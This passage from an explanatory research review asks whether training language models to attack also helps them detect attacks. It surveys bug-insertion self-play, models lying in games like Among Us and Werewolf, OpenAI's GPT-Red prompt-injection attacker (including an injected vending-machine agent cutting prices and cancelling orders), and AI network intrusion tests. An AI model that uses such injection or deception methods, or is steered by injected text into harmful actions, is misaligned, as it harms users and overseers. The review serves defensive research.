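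Competition between the two roles seems to have contributed little. When Wei and colleagues rewarded the inserter for producing valid bugs, regardless of how hard they were to fix, the model did almost as well. The inserter's instructions made a clearer difference. Without detailed instructions, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, and the fixer learned least from these. The fixer learned more when the inserter deleted larger pieces of code, and most when it combined deletions with reversals of historical changes.

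Wei and colleagues warn against letting the inserter become too capable. It could hide a randomly occurring failure in code that the fixer can't understand and set the failure rate to maximize its own reward, and the fixer would learn nothing. A less capable inserter could keep adjusting the difficulty of a single kind of bug and never try others. The researchers recommend keeping the inserter close to its original instructions and basing its bugs on varied real code.

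### Sharing weights made little difference

*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) compared one shared network with two separate ones in the same self-play game, using a 7-billion-parameter model and short Python programs. It also tested anchored self-play, a variant that steers the inserter towards realistic bugs. The table shows the average share of 508 broken programs that each fixer repaired.

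| Training | One shared network | Two networks |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 20.9% | 19.6% |
| Anchored self-play | 35.5% | 34.8% |

The shared network leads by about seven programs in the first row and four in the second, and the comparison doesn't include the variation between training runs. If sharing weights helps, the benefit is small. Plain self-play scored 29.1% in the main experiments, so the conditions must have differed. The difference may have been the length of training, since self-play's results tended to rise and then fall.

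Training a model to write programs didn't make it better at repairing them either. Choi and colleagues trained another copy to write correct programs from descriptions, which raised its success rate at that task from 21.7% to 31.8%, but its average repair rate fell from 25.8% to about 24%. More capable models can also succeed at one task and fail at the other. Anthropic's Sonnet failed 41% of the time to repair a faulty, human-edited draft of a program it could write from scratch, and succeeded 44% of the time when it couldn't write the program.

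### Which bugs are worth training on

Choi and colleagues' main test used the same 127 programming tasks with bugs from four sources. People planted some of the bugs and made others by editing a language model's faulty drafts. The rest were unedited mistakes by two models, Qwen-7B and GPT-OSS-20B.

| Share of bugs repaired, by source | No further training | Repair only | Self-play | Anchored self-play |
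|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted by people | 58.3% | 58.3% | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| Drafts edited by people | 30.8% | 30.7% | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen's mistakes | 7.1% | 10.2% | 8.7% | 21.3% |
| GPT-OSS's mistakes | 7.0% | 12.6% | 12.6% | 21.3% |
| Average | 25.8% | 27.9% | 29.1% | 36.1% |

The repair-only fixer trained on bugs from an inserter that was not updated during training, along with reference bugs from the same four sources as the test. Adding reference bugs to plain self-play raised self-play's average to 29.5%, only about eight programs ahead of repair-only training. With a different base model, plain self-play did slightly worse than repair-only training (21.6% against 22.3%).

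Plain self-play did better on DebugBench, an outside collection of 1,340 faulty Python programs. It repaired 58.7% of them, compared with 54.6% for repair-only training and 55.0% for the original model. This advantage probably came from the changing supply of bugs, since separate networks did nearly as well as a shared one in the other test.

A weakness of plain self-play is that the tests show whether an edit breaks a program, but not whether anyone would make such a mistake. As training continued, the inserter's bugs became harder to fix, while the fixer's performance on realistic bugs rose and then declined, especially on bugs that people had written or edited. This also happened when the inserter and fixer were separate networks, so shared weights were not the cause.

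Anchored self-play counters the drift with a pool of 900 reference bugs. The inserter earns a bonus when its edits resemble them, and the fixer sometimes trains on them directly. Either change alone raised the average repair rate by less than two points, but together they raised it by seven. Even a pool of 50 reference bugs helped. On DebugBench, anchored self-play beat plain self-play by only 1.6 points (60.3% against 58.7%), so much of its larger gain on the main test may have come from familiarity with that test's sources.

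A realistic bug can still be useless for training if the fixer always or never repairs it, because every attempt then earns the same reward. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave a fixer four attempts at each of 63 planted bugs. All four attempts failed on 47 of the bugs, and all four succeeded on three.

They therefore reward the inserter for bugs that the fixer can learn from, which they identify using a separate "teacher" model. A bug qualifies if the fixer always fails to repair it but the teacher succeeds at least half the time, and the fixer then trains on the teacher's repairs. A bug also qualifies if the fixer sometimes succeeds but the teacher does better. The inserter and fixer have separate weights.

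This training made the inserter's bugs easier to fix. The fixer repaired 24.0% of them in all four attempts, compared with 8.7% of the bugs from an inserter without this training. For the teacher, the share rose from 39.1% to 60.0%. Among the bugs that the fixer repaired in some attempts but not others, the teacher did better than the fixer on all nine from the trained inserter and on six of ten from the other inserter.

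The percentages are consistent with only about 25 bugs from each inserter. The comparison shows that the new bugs suited the training method better, but it didn't involve training a separate fixer on each set, so it doesn't show that they produced a better fixer. It suggests that the strongest attacker isn't necessarily the best one to train against, because this kind of fixer learns nothing from bugs it fails to fix on every attempt.

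The full system raised the fixer's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 27.7% to 31.7%. Liang and colleagues' reimplementation of Wei and colleagues' method reached 29.1% with the same base model. That gain of 1.4 points is about as large as the standard deviation between evaluations, which was 1.3 points. They started from only 101 problems, so a larger run might have shown a larger benefit.

### Repairing a bug is not detecting one

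In these experiments, each model that fixes bugs receives broken code and information about the tests the repaired code must pass. The model usually has to locate the fault, which is part of detection, but it never has to decide whether the code is faulty. The experiments therefore can't measure false alarms.

*Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt, 2021) describes an earlier system, BugLab, which trains two models together, a selector that inserts bugs and a detector that looks for them. Microsoft's *Finding and fixing bugs with deep learning* compares this to hide and seek. The selector can use the wrong variable, swap two arguments, or change an operator or a simple value such as True or False. The detector must decide whether the code contains a bug and, if it does, locate and repair it.

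The selector chooses five edits for each piece of code, and the detector trains on the edited versions and the original. The selector then trains to favour whichever edit gave the detector the highest loss. The two networks have the same design but separate weights, and the researchers discard the selector after training.

One version of the detector correctly located and repaired 26.2% of 2,374 real bugs when trained on a learned attacker's bugs, compared with 20.1% when trained on random bugs. For a second network design, the same change in training raised the rate from 16.5% to 22.9%. These results are better evidence for training with a learned attacker than the repair experiments, because the task includes detection and the test bugs are real. The first version scored 70.3% on randomly planted bugs, so tests on planted bugs can greatly overstate performance on real ones.

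Even the real-bug score is a poor measure of how useful the detector would be to a programmer. Allamanis and colleagues ran BugLab on popular open-source packages and found 19 previously unreported bugs, but reported a false positive rate of about 98%. They presumably mean that 98% of the warnings were wrong, not that the detector flagged 98% of correct code. At that rate, a programmer would have to check about 950 warnings to find the 19 bugs.

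### Planted vulnerabilities

Security flaws are harder to test for than ordinary bugs. A program can pass all its tests and still let an intruder in, because the tests usually cover what the program should do but don't cover everything it shouldn't do.

In *AVIATOR*, Lbath, Amini and colleagues (2025) used a group of language-model agents to plant vulnerabilities in existing code. The team checked small functions with a formal verification tool and had security researchers judge larger ones. Between 91% and 95% of the attempts produced the intended flaw. Adding these examples to the training data of separate detectors raised their average F1 by 22%.

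Reliably planting the intended flaw was not enough to make good training data. Two earlier methods, VGX and VulScribeR, succeed about 90% and 82% of the time. Yet detectors trained with AVIATOR's examples had an average F1 25% higher than those trained with VGX's, and only 3% higher than those trained with VulScribeR's. AVIATOR's examples raised F1 by 22% over using no planted examples, so VGX's must have made the detectors slightly worse on average. VGX changes a single statement at a time and covers 23 types of weakness, while AVIATOR covers 133, so variety may explain part of the difference. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' experiments, unrealistic malware also failed to help, no matter how much of it they used.

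AVIATOR's advantage over VulScribeR came from catching more vulnerabilities with no loss of precision, so it wasn't simply the result of flagging more code. But its inserter was never trained against a detector, and it imitates programmers' mistakes, whereas someone planting a flaw on purpose would also try to hide it from reviewers. *Toward Scalable Automated Repository-Level Datasets for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) proposes training a vulnerability inserter and a detector together on whole projects, which would extend BugLab's approach to security flaws.

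## Whether models that deceive well also spot deception

Researchers rarely train a model to deceive and then test it on detection, or the reverse, but many have measured both skills in existing models. If learning to deceive gives a model knowledge it can use for detection, good deceivers should tend to be good detectors. This pattern would be weak evidence, though, because a more capable model may be better at everything. Skilled deceivers that detect poorly would be more informative, since they would show that a model can have one skill without the other.

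### The Generative AI Paradox

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) tested the broader question of whether a model that produces good answers can also recognise them. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 two versions of 13 sets of language tasks, such as continuing a conversation or summarising an article. In one version, the model wrote an answer and crowd workers judged whether it was correct. In the other, the model had to choose the correct answer from a list. Crowd workers also did the choosing tasks and judged answers written by people.

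On 10 of the 13 collections, at least one model wrote better answers than people did but was worse than people at choosing the right answer from a set of options. Models had the most difficulty when the wrong options were subtly wrong. When choosing a summary, GPT-4 was right every time if the wrong options were obviously off topic, but only 19% of the time if they were close to correct. People's accuracy was high in both cases.

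The researchers also plotted scores for choosing answers against scores for writing them, with one point for each task. The slope was steeper for people than for GPT-4, which they took as a sign that the two skills are more tightly linked in people. But the human-written answers came from the original datasets, while crowd workers did the choosing, so the graph shows only that people as a group do well at both versions of the same tasks. It doesn't show that a person who writes better answers also judges them better.

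Later work has retested parts of this with other methods. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) gives examples of GPT-4 solving a problem but misjudging an answer to it, and of the reverse. *RefusalBench* (2025) is closer to attack and detection, because its models plant flaws in passages and then check whether the flaws are as intended. Writing a flaw usually seems to make a model a more lenient judge of it. On one of the two datasets, models passed 91.0% of their own work on average, compared with 82.1% when one model checked another's. Claude 4 Sonnet was an exception, passing 75.7% of its own work, compared with a pass rate of 97.3% in cross-checks.

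### Lying and catching liars in games

In a social deduction game, a few players have a secret role and must mislead the others, who discuss their suspicions and vote to expel someone. Researchers can have the same model play either side.

An early study found that the two skills improved together. O'Gara (2023), in *Hoodwinked*, had four OpenAI models play a murder mystery in which one player kills the others and the survivors vote after each death. Every model played the killer against every model, including itself. These are the averages over the four opponents:

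| Model | Banished when playing the killer | Banished the killer when playing the innocents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 52.5% | 29.8% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 61.0% | 34.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 28.8% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4 | 30.5% | 52.5% |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were clearly better in both roles, but they were also more capable in general. Some players could also identify the killer without catching a lie, because they had seen the murder. Eyewitnesses played by GPT-3.5 always voted correctly. Those played by Curie voted correctly 82% of the time without a discussion and 70% after one, so the killer could apparently persuade some of them to vote against what they had seen.

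Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, found the skills diverging. In the game they adapted, impostors kill crewmates on a spaceship, while the crewmates complete tasks and try to vote the impostors out. The researchers ran 2,054 games with 18 models and gave each model two Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess, one as an impostor and one as a crewmate. An impostor's expected chance of winning is

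E = 1 / (1 + 10^((crew's average rating − impostor's rating) / 400))

A win raises the rating by 32 × (1 − E) and a loss lowers it by 32 × E, where E is the expected chance of winning. An impostor rated 1,600 has a 64% expected chance of beating a crew that averages 1,500, so it gains about 12 points if it wins and loses about 20 if it doesn't.

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher ratings as impostors than other models. As crewmates, they had about the same ratings as smaller models that don't reason at length. Newer models were better impostors than older ones but not better crewmates.

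Part of this gap may come from the ratings. Each game had five crewmates and two impostors, drawn from a mix of models. One excellent detector among five crewmates affects the result less than one excellent liar among two impostors, so crewmate ratings would bunch together even if the models differed widely in detection. Crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks, and impostors by running out the clock, so the ratings don't measure only detection and deception.

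*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) scored individual statements instead of whole games. It used 100 games of Werewolf, in which two werewolves hide among six other players. After each statement, the speaker privately labelled it honest or deceptive, and the other players judged it. The other players flagged 57% of the deceptive statements (702 of 1,228 judgements) and 44% of the honest ones (213 of 483), so they could barely tell the two apart (AUROC between 0.55 and 0.58). These counts give an accuracy of 57%, although the paper reports 52%. Calling every statement deceptive would have been right 72% of the time.

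The figures for lying are harder to interpret. In the paper's summary, 31% of werewolves' turns are deceptive, but in its breakdown by role, werewolves labelled 56 of their 74 statements as deceptive. Villagers, who have little reason to lie, labelled 107 of their 150 that way, so the label evidently covers ordinary hedging and omission as well as lies told to win. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that models deceive better than they detect. But a low detection rate can't show which skill is stronger, because every uncaught lie is both a success for the liar and a failure for the listeners.

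### Measuring belief instead of wins

In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, using 21 mostly newer models and 8,718 games of Among Us. Before and after each discussion, he asked each player to estimate the probability that each of the others was an impostor. A crewmate's detection score is 1 minus the average squared error of these estimates. An impostor's deception score is the average fall in the crewmates' suspicion of it during the discussion. If their suspicion drops from 0.40 to 0.30, the impostor scores 0.10.

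When each model played against copies of itself, detection improved with size. Open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters averaged 0.80, and those with 26 to 70 billion averaged 0.83. Deception didn't improve with size. All 21 models had negative deception scores, meaning that crewmates suspected the impostor more after the discussion than before it. Models that were better at detection tended to score worse at deception, with a correlation of −0.75.

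The experiment would tend to produce this correlation even if the skills didn't conflict, so the evidence for a conflict is weaker than it looks. Each model has to deceive copies of itself, so a model that detects well has a harder task when it lies. The deception score also isn't compared with that of an impostor that stays silent. Discussion spreads information, and in O'Gara's game GPT-3.5 caught 43% of killers with discussion and 32% without it. If suspicion of a silent impostor would have risen by 0.30, but a lie limited the rise to 0.05, the impostor would score −0.05 despite having deceived the crew.

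Mirakhor's simulator also helped both sides. It alerted listeners when a player's claim contradicted the game's records, which made detection easier. It gave impostors a prepared alibi and a choice of three lies, which hid differences in how well models can invent a lie.

Even with this help, crewmates detected impostors poorly when there were two. In six-player games with two impostors, crewmates averaged 0.749, almost the same as the 0.75 a player would score by suspecting each of the four others equally once one crewmate has died.

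Mirakhor also had different models play each other, which removes the problem of models playing copies of themselves. In these games, crewmates' win-based ratings correlated strongly with their detection scores (0.81). Impostors' win-based ratings correlated only weakly with their deception scores (0.22), and that correlation could be due to chance. This casts doubt on Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's use of impostors' wins to measure deception, although the deception score is also imperfect.

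### Fooling a lie detector in one direction

Deception in a game also depends on movement, timing and votes. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) studied wording alone in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*. They trained a classifier that distinguished truthful personal accounts from deceptive ones with 78% accuracy. People and Llama 3.3 then rewrote accounts that the classifier had labelled correctly and confidently, trying to reverse the label without changing the meaning. Both had up to ten attempts and saw the classifier's label after each one.

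| Aim of the rewrite | People's success rate | Llama 3.3's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Make a lie read as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a true account read as a lie | 52.2% | 4.2% |

Llama made much the same changes whichever way it was trying to move the classifier. For example, it cut words about thinking in both tasks, whereas people cut them to make a lie sound true and added them to make a true account sound false. So the first row alone doesn't show that Llama understood deception far better than people did.

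Much of Llama's success didn't depend on instructions to deceive. When Pfründer and colleagues asked it only to paraphrase, without mentioning lies, a single rewrite led the classifier to label 35.4% of the lies as true. When they told it to fool the classifier, its first attempt succeeded 53.8% of the time.

A high attack success rate can therefore come from a tendency that happens to match a detector's weakness. A model that could identify the features the classifier associated with lies should have been able to add them as well as remove them. Pfründer and colleagues suggest that training models to be honest and helpful may have left Llama without a usable representation of deceptive language. They tested only one classifier and gave Llama no worked examples, so other models or instructions might do better.

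People's success in both directions doesn't show that they would make good detectors either. Pfründer and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people detect lies barely better than chance. They think people know roughly which cues matter, but the cues are too weak for reliable judgements. Their study didn't test its participants or Llama as detectors.

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) also compared people with a model, using the party game Mafia. The researchers asked GPT-4-Turbo to read game transcripts and name the two secret mafia members. It named at least one correctly in 52% of games between copies of GPT-4o and 59% of games between people. Random guessing would have done so in about 38% and 40%. This may mean GPT-4o lies better than people do. But its messages averaged 110 words and people's averaged six, so GPT-4-Turbo was reading very different material.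 The gap could also be due to chance, since there were only 35 model games and 28 human ones.

### Why liars might have the advantage

One explanation for weak detection is truth bias, a tendency to believe what others say. According to communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people assume a statement is honest unless something makes them suspicious. Pfründer and colleagues cite a finding by Markowitz and Hancock that language models inherit this bias from human writing and amplify it. *AVCORP* (2026) likewise notes that agents do not reliably distrust goals that a deceptive agent passes on.

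However, truth bias can't explain the results in Werewolf. The players flagged more than half of all statements, including 44% of the honest ones. They knew from the rules to expect liars, which may have removed any default trust. AUROC was also close to chance in these games, and a bias towards belief need not reduce AUROC because it works like a high threshold for flagging. Truth bias may still help explain why an unsuspecting assistant follows a dishonest request.

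That problem may be a lack of evidence. A liar knows the truth and needs only one acceptable story, while a listener has to judge every speaker from a few sentences. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found that a simple classifier applied to the internal activity of Phi-4, a Microsoft model, identified deceptive behaviour in their game with an AUROC of 0.99. They had trained the classifier on other text, in which a model was told to be honest or dishonest. The classifier may partly have picked up the model's role as impostor, but it still had access to signs of deception that no crewmate could see.

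In Among Us, an impostor may not need to lie well, or at all, to win. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) analysed 1,100 games played by Llama 3.2. Impostors mostly gave vague answers and rarely told outright lies, and deceptive speech had no reliable link to winning.

The rules also affect who wins. In Mirakhor's games between copies of the same model, crews won more than 92% of the time against one impostor, but only 46% or 65% of the time against two, depending on the size of the crew. In 26 of 37 pairs of models that swapped roles, the crew won more often whichever model played it. Milkowski and Weninger found that impostors won more often in their games, which they attribute partly to concealment being simpler than finishing the work and voting accurately. The choice of model may also have contributed, since a small Llama 3.2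 was the only one of Mirakhor's 21 models whose crews lost more games than they won. A model that wins 60% of its games as an impostor and 40% as a crewmate may therefore be no better at lying than at detecting lies.

None of these game studies trained a model in one role and tested it in the other. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso list training for deception as future work. The nearest evidence is Wei and colleagues' software experiment, in which training a model only to insert bugs made it worse at repairing them. To run a similar test with a game, researchers could train one copy of a model as an impostor and another on an unrelated task, then have both play as crewmates against the same unchanged impostors. They could score the copies' beliefs about who was lying instead of their wins, because wins also depend on the rules of the game.

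## Red-teaming models trained only to attack

The game studies tested models that had no special training in deception, whereas developers train red-teaming models almost entirely to attack. If learning to attack taught a model to detect attacks, these red-teaming models should be excellent detectors. But developers mainly use them to write training data for other models and to find those models' weaknesses. The largest published example is GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026.

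### How GPT-Red learned to attack

OpenAI started GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. It then gave GPT-Red about as much reinforcement learning as its recent production models had received. *GPT-Red* calls this the largest documented safety training run for a language model. Most of the training involved prompt injections, in settings that OpenAI adapted from ordinary tasks such as browsing, reading email and coding. Each round has six steps:

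1. The system picks a task, one of several defender models, and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as a single search result.
2. GPT-Red receives a goal, for example to make the defender leak simulated private data. It sees part of the defender's task but can't change the developer's instructions.
3. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it, and eventually submits a final version.
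4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for instance by altering something a real outsider couldn't reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
5. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and finishes the task.
6. Training updates both models, which have separate weights.

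Revising attacks helps even an attacker that isn't learning. In an OpenAI test, a model whose weights stayed fixed succeeded more often when it revised its attacks in response to the defender's behaviour than when it made the same number of independent attempts.

When OpenAI trained an attacker against a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of tactics. Training against many defenders with different strengths prevented this, because a tactic that beats one may fail against another. In an early run with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, so the attacker had learned to look for each defender's weaknesses.

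OpenAI also trained attackers against a fixed defender. These attackers did well mainly against that defender and were more likely to repeat one tactic. OpenAI gives no figures for this comparison. In self-play, later versions of the attacker were better against nearly every version of the defender, including early ones.

### How far the attacks carry over

OpenAI tested GPT-Red in scenarios from a 2025 contest in which people tried to plant prompt injections. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants. Some of this gap comes from testing attacks on the target first rather than from training. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to write an attack without testing it, and much better when it could test attacks first, but GPT-Red did better still. OpenAI cautions that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red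 would never consider.

A second test suggests that training matters most on hard problems. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to extract data from a coding agent in ten scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but on the harder ones GPT-5.5 stopped making progress while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks. GPT-Red also successfully attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the live agent to cut one product's price to $0.50, order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

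In a smaller project, *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to write attacks for any goal described in ordinary language. During training, a language model judged each attack against a checklist written for that attack's goal. The researchers then tested the attacker on goals it had not trained on, such as getting a model to produce malware. For these tests, they replaced the judge with simple programs that checked the target's reply for particular signs.

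| Attack success rate | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Goals used in training | 33.9% | 85% |
| New goals | 20.9% | 29.4% |

Another version, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on the new goals. Training therefore added about 51 points on familiar goals and 8 to 17 on new ones. The change in scoring may explain part of the difference, since the programs can miss a successful attack or count harmless code as malware. But success on some new goals peaked early in training, while success on familiar goals was still rising, a sign of overfitting. The target's weights never changed during training, so this result fits OpenAI's finding that attacker-only training produces narrower attackers.

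### What GPT-5.6 gained

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on some of GPT-Red's attacks. It split one set by how often the attacks had worked against another model, trained on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out one dataset from each broad type of task, and all agentic coding tasks, in which a model edits files and runs programs. These are the main results from *GPT-Red* and OpenAI's announcement. Direct injections are user messages that try to override a developer's instructions.

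| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | 0.05% succeeded |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the contest's scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Attacks that people wrote for the contest | None succeeded |
| Held-out strong attacks, datasets and agentic coding | GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% |

The last row, which covers material unlike the training data, shows much weaker robustness than the first, although OpenAI notes that ambiguous or mislabelled tests sometimes make a perfect score impossible. The 4% is not directly comparable with GPT-Red's 84% against GPT-5.1, because the 84% is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found a successful attack, while the 4% is an average over attempts. An attacker who keeps trying could succeed in more than 4% of scenarios.

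GPT-Red could revise its attacks after seeing GPT-5.6's responses, which makes the second test harder than a fixed collection of attacks. But GPT-Red had learned to attack earlier models, and a new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might do better. The human-written attacks are independent of GPT-Red, but they predate GPT-5.6.

OpenAI compares GPT-5.6 with its predecessors, not with a copy trained without GPT-Red's attacks. Robustness to one class of attacks, which imitate the model's own reasoning, rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's attacks probably account for much of that gain, because an early version of GPT-Red discovered this class and OpenAI could then train against it. But the models also differ in other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from GPT-Red's attacks.

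A smaller experiment gives better evidence for the method. OpenAI trained defenders against three attackers: a fixed model that wrote attacks without testing them, a fixed model that could test and revise them, and a model that trained alongside the defender. The defender trained against the third attacker was the most robust to attacks held out from training. However, that attacker was more skilled and also constantly changing, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. In AdvGame, training against an attacker that never learned to jailbreak had produced most of the defender's improvement.

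OpenAI says that GPT-5.6's other abilities did not suffer and that its robustness did not come from refusing legitimate requests. OpenAI tested for such refusals but gives no figures.

### A detector that nobody tested

GPT-5.6 seems to detect some of the attacks it resists. In several examples in *GPT-Red*, it labels the planted text an injection in its private reasoning before ignoring it. This is closer to detection than a safe reply alone, but all the examples contain attacks, so they don't show how often GPT-5.6 would give the same label to a harmless email that contains instructions.

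OpenAI reports no test of GPT-Red itself as a detector. The gain in robustness went to another model, through training data.

OpenAI could easily run the missing test because it has both GPT-Red and GPT-5.5, the model GPT-Red started from. Both models could label the same mix of clean web pages and pages containing human-written injections. If GPT-Red caught more of the injections at the same false positive rate, OpenAI would still need a control model that had trained for as long and studied GPT-Red's attacks without writing any.

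### Access and refusals

Models that are good at attacking are dangerous if misused. OpenAI says GPT-Red could break nearly every model it was tested against, up to and including GPT-5.5. If it leaked, GPT-5.6's robustness would not protect people who used older models. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that OpenAI refuses to release it.

Keeping one attack model private doesn't prevent others from training their own. Padmakumar and colleagues used an open model and open-source software, and they published their prompt templates. They acknowledge that red-teaming methods can also help attackers, but argue that access to these tools will, on balance, help developers build less vulnerable systems. They leave testing whether their model's attacks are useful for training defenders to future work, so their paper shows better attacks but not better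 defences. Training GPT-Red took a much stronger starting model and far more computing power, so keeping it private may still delay misuse.

Learning to write attacks might also make a model more willing to help with other harmful requests. OpenAI doesn't report how GPT-Red responds to such requests. It did mix some standard tasks into GPT-Red's training to preserve honesty and the ability to follow instructions. This suggests it expected attack training alone to weaken other abilities, just as training a model only to insert bugs weakened its ability to fix them.

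NVIDIA's researchers turned a safety-trained model into an effective attacker, but this is weak evidence that attack training removes refusals. A third of the model's attacks on the training goals already worked before it had any attack training. Its instructions presented the task as helping a security engineer, and its safety training evidently didn't stop it from complying.

Some developers, including AdvGame's, avoid refusals from the start. In its smaller experiments, OpenAI used a "helpful-only" attacker, a model without the usual training to refuse. Such an attacker is dangerous even if attack training does no further damage. To measure that damage, researchers could give the same plain harmful requests to a safety-trained model before and after attack training, and to a copy trained for as long on harmless tasks.

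### Robust models as sources of attacks

A model can also help attackers without learning to write an attack. Image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels them. Someone who has a classifier's weights can calculate which changes to the pixels will increase its error most. An attacker who lacks the target's weights can do the calculation on another model, called a surrogate, and hope the altered image fools the target too.

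The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers calculate such changes throughout training and teach the classifier to label the altered images correctly. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested whether this also makes the classifier a better surrogate. They used four small network designs as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They used each surrogate to alter 2,000 images, changing each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on the altered images, so lower figures mean more effective attacks.

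| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

The fairest comparisons are within a column, where the targets are the same. Replacing an ordinary surrogate with an adversarially trained one lowered the accuracy of ordinary targets by about 6 points and that of adversarially trained targets by 35 points. Awad and colleagues think that adversarial training leads different networks to rely on similar features of an image. An attack that disrupts those features in one network should then disrupt them in others.

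An influential earlier paper, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), seems to disagree. It found that attacks transferred less well between two adversarially trained networks than between two ordinary ones. The studies calculated their attacks differently, which may explain the conflict. The 2017 experiments still agree with the later study in one respect, because adversarial training protected a network against attacks from every kind of surrogate except another adversarially trained network.

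A developer who publishes a robust classifier's weights may therefore give attackers a better surrogate. This risk differs from that of releasing GPT-Red, because an outside program, rather than the classifier itself, calculates the attack from the weights. It is unclear whether robust language models pose the same risk, since their attackers usually write readable text instead of adjusting pixels.

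### Attack and defence scores in cybersecurity

Testers have measured how well general-purpose models both break into computer systems and analyse intrusions, which allows another comparison between attack and defence. The clearest recent attack results are in the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). However, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start.

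*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, reports a similar improvement on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use real systems. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of them, and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. OpenAI also tested how often the two models refuse jailbreaks that ask for help with cyberattacks.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | Never solved | Solved in every completed run |
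| FrontierCyber challenges solved | 15% | 38% |
| Cyber jailbreaks refused | 59% | 91.5% |

Attack skill and resistance to jailbreaks rose together, but this is weak evidence that one caused the other. OpenAI attributes the rise in refusals to new training techniques for robustness. It also makes the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts OpenAI considers high-risk. The refusal rate therefore depends partly on which requests OpenAI decides the model should refuse, and a high rate on jailbreaks doesn't measure how many legitimate security questions the model also refuses. The AI Security Institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy tests, and their attack skill remained intact.

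None of these figures measures whether the models can detect an intrusion. The nearest test is in *CyberSOCEval*, by Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025) at Meta and the security company CrowdStrike. They ran malware in an isolated environment, recorded what it did, and gave language models the records and 609 multiple-choice questions. Another 588 questions covered published reports about attackers and their methods. Models answered 23% to 34% of the malware questions correctly and 43% to 53% of the report questions.

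Comparing these low scores with Astra's success at breaking into networks is unfair in several ways. Deason and colleagues tested models from before GPT-5, and found that newer and larger models tended to do better. Their scoring is also strict, because a question can have several correct options and a model gets credit only if it selects all of them and nothing else. If a model classifies each of seven options correctly 86% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get the whole question right only about 35% of the time. Random guessing would score less than 1% on the malware questions, so the models could clearly interpret some of what they read.

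One result suggests that defensive analysis lags behind other skills. Models that reason at length before answering are much better than others at coding and mathematics, but they had no such advantage in security analysis. Deason and colleagues suspect that developers had not trained them to reason about it. If so, models may need to practise defence to get better at it, regardless of what they have learned about attacking.

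The malware questions also can't measure false alarms, because every record comes from a malicious program. A security team has to find a few intrusions among a lot of ordinary activity. In a fairer comparison, one copy of a model would try to break into a network, and a second copy would read the logs from that attack mixed with logs from days without an attack on the same network. Testers could then count the intrusions the second copy found at a fixed false positive rate. The logs should also include attacks by people and by other models, since a copy might find its own methods unusually easy to recognise.

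### When defenders need strong attackers

Developers can justify attack training as a way to test their systems, even if it doesn't teach detection. They need to know whether those systems will withstand a capable attacker, and testing with a weak one doesn't show this. OpenAI says that its latest models had already reached the limit of commonly used robustness tests. In the coding agent experiment, a developer who used only GPT-5.5 would have missed the harder attacks that GPT-Red found.

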